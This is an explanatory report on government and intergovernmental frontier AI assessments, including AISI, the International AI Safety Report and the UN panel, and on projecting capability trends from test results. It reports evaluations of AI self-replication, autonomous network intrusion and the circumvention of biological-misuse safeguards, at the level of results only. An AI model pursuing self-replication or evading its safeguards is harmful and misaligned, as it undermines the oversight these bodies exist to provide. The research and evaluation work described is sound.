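# Government-commissioned reports on frontier AI trajectories and whether they support binding rules

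## What these reports are and who produces them

Governments commission reports on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to find out what the models can do and where the technology is heading. A recent example is a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests such models. The government published the letter on 30 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), its central judgement is that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though the institute added that it remained highly uncertain.

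General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, from summarising a document to writing software, while a narrow system does one. The boundary between them is unclear. The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023) excluded the image generator DALL·E 3 as too narrow, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it as an example of general-purpose AI. The UK paper defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 that meant the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Those models are no longer at the frontier, so a finding about "frontier AI" needs a date.

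A trajectory is the path of AI capabilities over time, both measured and projected. Bengio and colleagues report that over the course of 2025, AI agents (systems that work through a task with little human supervision) went from reliably finishing some programming jobs that take a person under ten minutes to finishing some that take about half an hour. They think it plausible that progress in the years to 2030 slows, keeps its pace or speeds up dramatically.

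The measured part of the trajectory is based mostly on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such a score can overstate a model's ability, because the model may do worse on messy real work. It can also be too low, and the discussion paper noted in 2023 that users often discover abilities that testing before release missed.

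An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download it. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases models this way. The developer cannot recall the model once it is published, so a legal power to withdraw products from the market would have little effect on it.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about safety that no AI-specific law requires. In July 2023 many leading AI companies made such commitments, which covered testing their models for risks and finding ways to label AI-generated material. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) collected such practices but stated that ministers were not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies".

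A binding rule is a legal duty that an authority can enforce with a sanction. An example is a law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents within a fixed number of days and lets a regulator fine those that miss the deadline. A report can recommend such a law without changing anyone's obligations. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* (2026), by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound safety reporting. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but the review itself created no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out.

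### Who asks and who writes

Who commissions a report and who writes it both affect what the writers can see and what they are free to conclude. Sometimes a government asks outside experts, as Britain did for the *International AI Safety Report*. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* includes a 2024 statement by Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, that she had commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to produce the report. Outside experts do not answer to a minister for their findings, but they depend mainly on published research, and AI developers have commercial reasons to withhold much of what they know.

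A government body can also write its own assessment. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has forecast how AI will affect hacking up to 2027, and it ties phrases such as "realistic possibility" to fixed ranges of probability so that readers cannot interpret them loosely. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice, describes five possible futures and carries a notice that it is not government policy. PM&C's review, by contrast, is mostly about policy. Officials can use material that outsiders never see, such as intelligence assessments, but they also work for the ministers whose policies their findings may cast doubt on.

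Intergovernmental assessments come from organisations that states run jointly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, drew up four scenarios of AI progress to 2030, which Bengio and colleagues used. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose remit extends beyond frontier risks. The *International AI Safety Report* comes close to this category but fits better among the reports by outside experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of its advisory panel, but the panel only gives advice, and the writers have full discretion over the text. Britain also started the project and helps to run its secretariat.

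A committee of legislators, not a minister, starts a parliamentary inquiry. The committee picks the subject, calls witnesses and sends its recommendations to the government, which in Britain has two months to respond. Two British committees reported on AI in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals mainly with uses of AI that already affect people, such as facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry concerns frontier AI directly. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it opened on 13 October with evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. The committee put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind at the same session,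 then questioned AISI and senior officials.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, largely considers whether expert assessment is enough without legal powers, and concludes that it is not. The committee wrote that AISI is not a regulator. It warned that companies that cooperate only by choice may not show the institute a new model before launch or report an incident, and that nothing need happen if the state disputes a company's view that its model is safe. It listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to inspect a model or halt its deployment.

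The committee can be no better informed about the technology than its witnesses, because Members of Parliament cannot test a model and the committee agreed its text only four weeks after the opening session. It can, however, settle whether a British authority has the power to stop a release by looking at the law.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is hard to classify. It belongs to the government, and its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Yet its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reads much like a research laboratory's work. The report compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology, for example. AISI staff also share the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and AISI gave evidence to the Commons inquiry. The institute has therefore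 contributed to three of the four kinds of document, so it makes sense to classify each document by who asked for it and who signed it, and not to classify the institute itself. On that basis, the trends report and the letter to Burnham are both a government body's own assessments, however scientific their contents.

That leaves AISI dependent on the government that funds it and on companies that may refuse it access. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. The November letter is only modest evidence of independence. AISI's directors put an alarming judgement in writing, and the Prime Minister's Office published it. But the warning suited the prime minister's purposes, since Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day while arguing for an agreement on AI among the G20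 countries. Publication of a finding that Burnham would have preferred to keep private would be stronger evidence.

### Bletchley and the papers written for it

This series of reports began with the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, convened at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes the three papers the government prepared for the summit, one of which was a discussion paper. Another, *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, came from the Government Office for Science, which consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023 and set out scenarios to 2030. The third, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew on intelligence assessments and judged that by 2025 AI was more likely to amplify existing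 risks than to create wholly new ones.

The government's discussion paper *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, published on 25 October 2023, made the most general argument. It began from scaling laws, the finding that language models get predictably better at guessing the next word of a text, the task developers first train them on, as computing power and data increase. The computing power used for training had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Training data was growing by more than 50% a year, and better algorithms were roughly halving the computing power needed for a given result each year. The paper argued that because each of these can drive progress separately, a limit on one was unlikely to stop AI as a whole, and that rapid progress would probably continue for several years. It was more cautious about the period after 2030, because by then a single training run might cost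 hundreds of billions of pounds and developers would need more good data than the internet readily supplies.

The paper conceded that nobody could reliably predict which specific capabilities a larger model would gain. This weakens the argument, because safety depends on specific capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a bank's computers, rather than on next-word prediction itself. The paper had much better evidence that models would improve than that they would be able to do a particular dangerous thing by a given date. Its general forecast has held up, but some of the detail was soon out of date. The paper observed that AI agents struggled with most tasks and often got stuck in loops. Within little more than two years, Bengio and colleagues were describing agents that could reliably do some programming tasks that would take a person half an hour.

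The paper made no legal proposals and concluded that more research was necessary. The government labelled it a contribution to discussion, not a policy position. Eight outside experts, including Bengio, commented on drafts without endorsing the final paper.

At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed in the Bletchley Declaration on a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI (UK government, 2023). Some of the governments and companies present also agreed to state-led testing of new models before release, and Britain launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Britain also commissioned Bengio to chair what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the writers to summarising existing research, without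 making policy or regulatory recommendations. An interim edition appeared just before the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in January 2025.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants expected voluntary commitments to need a legal or regulatory footing "in due course". It also records a suggestion that governments should, in some circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe. The participants left both ideas for later meetings, but work on the evidence began at once.

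The table below covers the main British, Australian and international reports from then until November 2026. The three that recommend policy all date from September 2026 or later. Parliamentary committees wrote two of them, and the third, PM&C's review, followed an incident in which an OpenAI system affected Services Australia, a government agency.

| Date | Report | Who asked | Who wrote | Method | Recommends policy? |
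|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* | UK government, for the Bletchley summit | UK government; eight outside experts commented | Review of research and of trends in computing power, data and algorithms | No; calls for more research |
| October 2023 | *Future Risks of Frontier AI* | UK government, for the summit | Government Office for Science | Desk research, over 50 experts, scenarios to 2030 | No |
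| October 2023 | *Safety and security risks of generative AI to 2025* | UK government, for the summit | UK government | Sources including intelligence assessments | No |
| May 2024 | *International AI Safety Report*, interim edition | UK government, with the summit countries' support | Bengio and outside experts | Synthesis of existing research | No |
| January 2025 | *International AI Safety Report 2025* | As above | Bengio and about 100 experts | Synthesis of existing research | No |
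| May 2025 | Assessment of AI and cyber threats to 2027 | NCSC itself | NCSC | Expert judgement on a fixed scale of probability | No |
| December 2025 | *Frontier AI Trends Report* | AISI itself | AISI | Capability evaluations | No |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report*, second edition | As for the first | Bengio and colleagues | Synthesis of research, with forecasts and OECD scenarios | No |
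| By June 2026 | *AI Scenarios 2030* | Government Office for Science itself | Government Office for Science, with outside experts | Five scenarios | No |
| September 2026 | *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* | The committee itself | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Evidence from witnesses | Yes |
| By 10 November 2026 | *Rapid Review* of an AI-driven cyber incident | Australian government | PM&C | Study of one incident and the official response | Yes, 18 recommendations |
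| 18 November 2026 | *Guardrails for growth* | The committee itself | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Hearings and written evidence | Yes, on each of ten gaps |

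## What governments ask for and how independent the authors are

The government that commissions a report sets its mandate. Some mandates limit the authors to summarising the evidence. Others allow them to offer principles for policy, or to propose specific measures such as a new agency or a deadline for reporting incidents.

Governments that disagree about regulation can more easily support the same report if its mandate is limited to evidence. China and the European Union have binding rules on AI and Britain has no law specific to frontier AI, yet all three take part in the *International AI Safety Report*. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued from the experience of climate change that countries that want to act together should first agree on the facts. The drawback is that such a report offers ministers no advice on what to decide. Its authors can point out that companies test their own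 models, but they can't recommend a law requiring someone else to test them. They still choose which subjects to cover, and that choice can affect what ministers worry about. Bengio and colleagues, for example, dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

Reports that recommend principles go further but leave the details to legislators. The experts who advised California's governor on frontier AI in 2025 took this approach. Many people can accept the principle that developers should be open about their safety tests, and it will still make sense when today's models are obsolete. But it does not settle which developers must publish, what they must publish or who checks it, so a company and its critics may both endorse the principle and then disagree about the bill.

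When a report recommends a specific measure, a government can adopt or reject it, and outsiders can later check which it did. In 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary expert group, proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the General Assembly established both in August 2025. But people who dislike a proposal may dismiss the evidence along with it. Gladstone AI, a company that the US State Department paid to study AI risks, recommended legal limits on the computing power used in training, so readers encountered its account of the risks as part of the case for a contentious law. Authors may also lack the expertise to recommend measures, since someone who can measure how well a model writes malicious code has no special knowledge of which agency should have the power to stop its release.

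### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned this report, but the rules it published in February 2024, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, gave the chair, Bengio, the final decision on the first edition's scope, writers and wording. Each country that had attended the Bletchley summit could nominate a member of an Expert Advisory Panel, as could the UN. The panel had to meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts. When members disagreed, the chair and the secretariat tried to bring them to a consensus. If that failed, the chair decided, so a government's nominee could not force the removal of a finding. A member who still objected could ask for the objection to appear in a footnote or an appendix.

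Governments have nominated both officials and people from outside government. The members listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 include Canada's Chief Science Advisor, who works for the government, and a Brazilian professor of computer science. The notice also commits members to promoting the findings in their own countries. That gives officials a reason to read the report and the writers early warning of what governments will find unconvincing.

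The secretariat has a less visible influence. Under the 2024 rules, it advises the chair on whom to recruit and on how to make the text suitable for policymakers. It also convenes the panel, collates its comments and coordinates the resulting edits. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues list nine secretariat staff from AISI and five from Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Staff who sort hundreds of comments can affect which ones get attention, even if the chair has the last word. They also work for institutes that do research on the report's subject. The UK government (2025) seems to regard the arrangement as temporary, since it agreed to provide the secretariat only until the participating countries settle on a long-term international home.

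The most likely reason for the ban on policy recommendations is the range of governments involved, since a call for licensing, or for leaving companies alone, would have driven away some of the report's backers. Someone arguing about binding rules can't cite the lack of a call for regulation as evidence that the writers thought regulation unnecessary, because they had agreed not to address the question.

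The 29 countries that nominated panel members for the 2026 edition include China, India, Japan and Saudi Arabia, but not the United States, although the 2025 edition had named its Commerce Department. Bengio said the US government commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The government gave no public reason.

The report kept American expertise after it lost the US government's support. Its writers include researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed a draft. The loss matters politically because the US government has the most direct authority over most of the leading developers and has not accepted the report as a common starting point.

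### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a similar mandate but a much wider scope. Its 40 members assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and their annual reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. The United Nations says the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office. Guterres then proposed 40 names to the General Assembly. He had to weigh expertise against region and gender, consider nominations from governments, and take no more than two people of any nationality. The 40 members, 19 women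 and 21 men, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

Bengio therefore leads both of the main international assessments. Two other members of the Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

The appointments went to a vote in February 2026 because the United States demanded one. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US delegation called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the project but saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert nominated by Russia. Two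 American scientists sit on the Panel despite their government's vote.

The Panel published its first findings on 1 July 2026, about four months after it first met. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
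- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

The report's main warning is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Governments discussed it in Geneva the following week.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the Panel for describing AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning anyone who builds them. Salvaggio compares this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD wrote of systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, and the EU's AI Act also left it out but described systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's definition doesn't mention design either. Salvaggio fears that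 governments will copy the wording and lose sight of the companies responsible.

The Panel's own text partly answers this. In a passage Salvaggio quotes, the members attribute harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions", which people make. The AI Act also defines AI without referring to "human-defined" objectives, yet it holds companies responsible by placing duties on providers in separate articles. Legislators would have to add such duties whichever definition they used, including the Panel's. Salvaggio also links the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, but that is harder to establish because 40 people from many disciplines agreed on the text.

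### Funding, authors, text and access

The Panel has only partly disclosed its funding. It names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. A week after the Panel's preliminary report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had given no amounts or conditions for this funding and had published no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the criticism did not come from an opponent of the idea.

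The UN requires Panel members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But only the UN can read these disclosures, so they do not help outsiders decide whether to trust a finding. The European Commission publishes the declarations of the experts on its own scientific panel on AI, and the UN could do the same. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such links do not prove that anyone changed a finding, but they considerably strengthen the case for publishing the declarations.

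The choice of authors may also introduce bias. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* offered no pay, so members have to earn their living elsewhere. Four of the 40 work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Tony Oweke's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Excluding company employees would remove a possible source of bias, but also some of the people who best understand how companies build frontier models. Tucker and colleagues worry more about the choice of topics. They found that the preliminary report covered frontier and catastrophic risks more fully than harms from existing systems, which matches the research interests of some prominent members. The Panel had not explained how it set its priorities.

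Fears of political influence are easiest to check by looking at who controls the text. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, and Tucker and colleagues asked whether the AI panel faced anything comparable. The UN says that its secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval. The members also claim full discretion over the content, and the staff who helped draft it answered to them on substance. This is a fairly clear answer about the wording, but not about the agenda or the timetable, which the Panel does not fully control.

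Oweke recounts that developing countries asked for a channel for states to guide the Panel's administration and governance, and that richer countries strongly opposed it. The resolution they adopted left the Panel's working methods vague. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, had proposed a compromise in which an advisory council could revise the text and approve it by a two-thirds majority. Such arrangements give governments a stake in the result, but they are slow. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and a report on frontier AI would be out of date long before then.

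Oweke writes that member states also did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. The office coordinates the secretariat anyway. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the two because the office has its own policy aims. They also want the Panel to publish competing scientific views where its members disagree. The preliminary report records only that members broadly agree and need not endorse every point, whereas the 2024 rules for the *International AI Safety Report* at least let a dissenting adviser add a footnote.

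Neither group of experts has a right to test unreleased models. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns about companies assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from those companies and groups close to them. Better evidence would require such access, and most of the bodies that have it are part of government.

### The US testing centre

The American body with the best access is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its access depends on agreements with developers, and it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

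The US AI testing centre's independence from the White House has since become doubtful. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

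The Associated Press reported on 8 November, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. The centre had no permanent leader at the time. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months.

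Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. An official had told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department was poor and that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

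That defence has some force. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre, so a direct line to the White House might give its results more effect. None of these accounts shows that an official altered a result. But the White House also promotes American leadership in AI, and an unwelcome finding could now stay there unseen. The halt to publication makes this worse, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's reviews with AISI's results or with what companies say about their own models, which might have revealed a softened finding. Some details of a model's hacking ability should stay secret, but the centre should publish edited reviews rather than none.

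### A Chinese report with no named commissioner

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026, names no government as its commissioner, although it resembles a Chinese counterpart to these official assessments. Its publisher is a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing organisation that grew out of an annual event the Chinese government began holding in 2014. Qiao of Renmin University, Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. Ó hÉigeartaigh also chairs the European Commission's scientific panel.

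The writing group came from Chinese institutions, including the conference itself. Contributors included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, state-owned telecommunications companies, state media and some foreign experts. According to a disclaimer, the report's conclusions represent no person, institution or country, so it cannot be read as a statement of Chinese policy. But with so many state-linked contributors, it is unlikely to contain much that Beijing finds objectionable.

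The programme set its own mandate, which goes beyond summarising evidence. Qiao and colleagues assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the researchers recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and the option of shutting a system down. They also want countries to coordinate their safety tests and check whether developers keep their commitments. Much of this could appear in a Western report. Public information is a weak basis for the country assessment, however, because a published incident-reporting scheme may not operate in practice.

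## Projecting progress from test results

Qiao and colleagues could only compare what countries had published, whereas a testing body can run the models. If it gives each new model the same tasks, it can plot the results against time and extend the line forward. Many of the figures governments quote for the speed of AI progress come from this procedure, and small choices within it can change those figures several-fold.

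### How evaluators build a trend

The evaluator first chooses a set of tasks and times skilled people on them. METR, a research non-profit whose method AISI has adopted, uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security that a program can mark. METR pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

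Next, the evaluator runs a model on every task several times (six, in METR's case) and records how often it succeeds. Models usually fail more often as tasks get longer, so the evaluator fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results:

p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L/H)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time L, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as L increases. When L equals H, the chance is one half, so H is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter as long, so a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%.

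A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work on its own. METR says that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

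Finally, the evaluator plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates and fits a second curve. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. METR did not use a curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. But such a curve looks exponential at first, so a good fit to past data does not rule out a plateau.

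To extend the trend, the evaluator uses the formula

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon today, t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months. Suppose the horizon is now one hour. If d is 8 months, the next 24 months contain three doublings and the horizon reaches 8 hours, or one working day. If d is 4 months, they contain six doublings and it reaches 64 hours, or eight working days. Halving the doubling time squares the growth, so a modest error in d becomes a large error in a forecast two years ahead.

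### AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute published the fullest official set of such trends in December 2025, after two years of testing more than 30 systems. It normally ran each model ten times on each task. The institute has no legal power to obtain models, so it can test only those that companies share with it or release to the public.

| Area | What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
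|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 |
| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% by mid-2025 |
| Self-replication | Success on 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% by summer 2025 |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, compared with people who have PhDs | About 40% lower in 2022 | About 60% higher in 2025 |
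| Safeguards | Time an expert needed to get round protections against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber task that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months and treated that figure as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the pace may have been faster.

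The figures for safeguards don't form a trend in the same sense, and the rise from ten minutes to seven hours is not a sound basis for projection. It compares two models, and AISI found that the strength of a model's protections depended mostly on how much effort its developer had put into them. More capable models were hardly any better protected, and AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested.

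AISI wrote that the report "should not be read as a forecast". It also withheld the names of the models and the details of its most sensitive tests. There are good security reasons for withholding the test details, but outsiders cannot reproduce the results, and a minister who relies on them has to trust AISI.

### Why percentage scores are hard to extend

AISI reported that the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. A straight-line projection from these two figures cannot hold for long, because the same rise of about 40 percentage points would bring the rate to about 90% after another interval of the same length and to about 130% after one more.

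A better method uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a score of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, so the odds grew ninefold. If they grow ninefold again, they become 9 to 1, or 90%, matching the straight-line projection. After one more interval they become 81 to 1, or about 99%.

Both methods predict 90% for the next interval, so a score of 90% would not show which method was right. The odds method cannot produce an impossible score, but two data points are far too few to establish that the odds grow at a constant rate.

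Percentages also make late progress look smaller than it is. An improvement from 90% to 99% adds only nine points, but it cuts failures by a factor of ten. If an attack needs ten steps in a row to work, each with an independent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 35% of the time at 90% per step and about 90% of the time at 99%. A chart of scores would show progress flattening out while the model was becoming reliable enough to be dangerous.

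Time horizons avoid this problem because a task can always be longer. The evaluator still has to find longer tasks, however.

### Faster estimates in 2026

AISI planned regular editions of the trends report but had listed no second one on its blog by late October 2026. It published new measurements separately instead. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a one-hour horizon grows to about 34 hours in two years, compared with 8 hours under the earlier estimate.

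AISI left out each model in turn to check whether any single one was responsible for the result, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This supports the direction and rough speed of the trend, but even this narrow range gives projections of 28 to 58 hours after two years. METR's data on software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The two organisations test many of the same models on related skills, so their agreement is weaker support than a match from an unrelated field would be.

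Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

A curve fitted to past results doesn't show what will change the pace of progress. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, and could not keep doing so once this training took up a large share of their computing budgets. AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop new ones, could instead speed up growth.

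AISI's latest result does not look like a slowdown, at least in hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. Both models in the title solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

### When models outgrow the tests

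An evaluator can only measure a model's horizon if the model fails some of the tasks. AISI's main set of cyber tasks has only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time. This result shows that the model's horizon is long, but not whether it is 15 hours or 50.

METR has the same difficulty. In January, METR (2026) went from 14 to 31 tasks of at least eight hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) soon described the larger set as "nearly saturated". By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

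Evaluators respond by building harder tests, but the new ones may not last either. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. One of these, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer".

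A single range is also a poor basis for a trend. The Zero Energy test shows that AI crossed a threshold somewhere between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but not how far past it GPT-6 Astra is, so it can't be used to estimate a rate of progress.

### Tasks that differ from real work

Tasks that a computer can mark have a clear goal and include everything needed to complete them, unlike most jobs. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also likens its human timings to those of a new employee or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would often be faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace an experienced programmer for a day.

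AISI's tasks are narrower still. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 tasks that test particular skills, such as finding a weakness in a program, at four levels of difficulty. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks it uses to calculate time horizons, and experts estimated how long the rest would take people.

A uniform error in the timings would not change the doubling time. If every estimate were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would double too. Errors that grow with the length of the task would be more serious, because they would change the slope of the trend. AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

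METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether the trend holds for other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and some of the data were less reliable than METR's own. This gives some reason to expect rapid doubling in fields that nobody has tested as thoroughly, but much less reason to assume that a model with a ten-hour horizon in software also has one in accountancy, for example.

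### Tools and computing budgets

Test results depend on the software around a model, known as a scaffold, which lets it use tools and split a problem into steps. For the trends report, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model without changing the model. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points.

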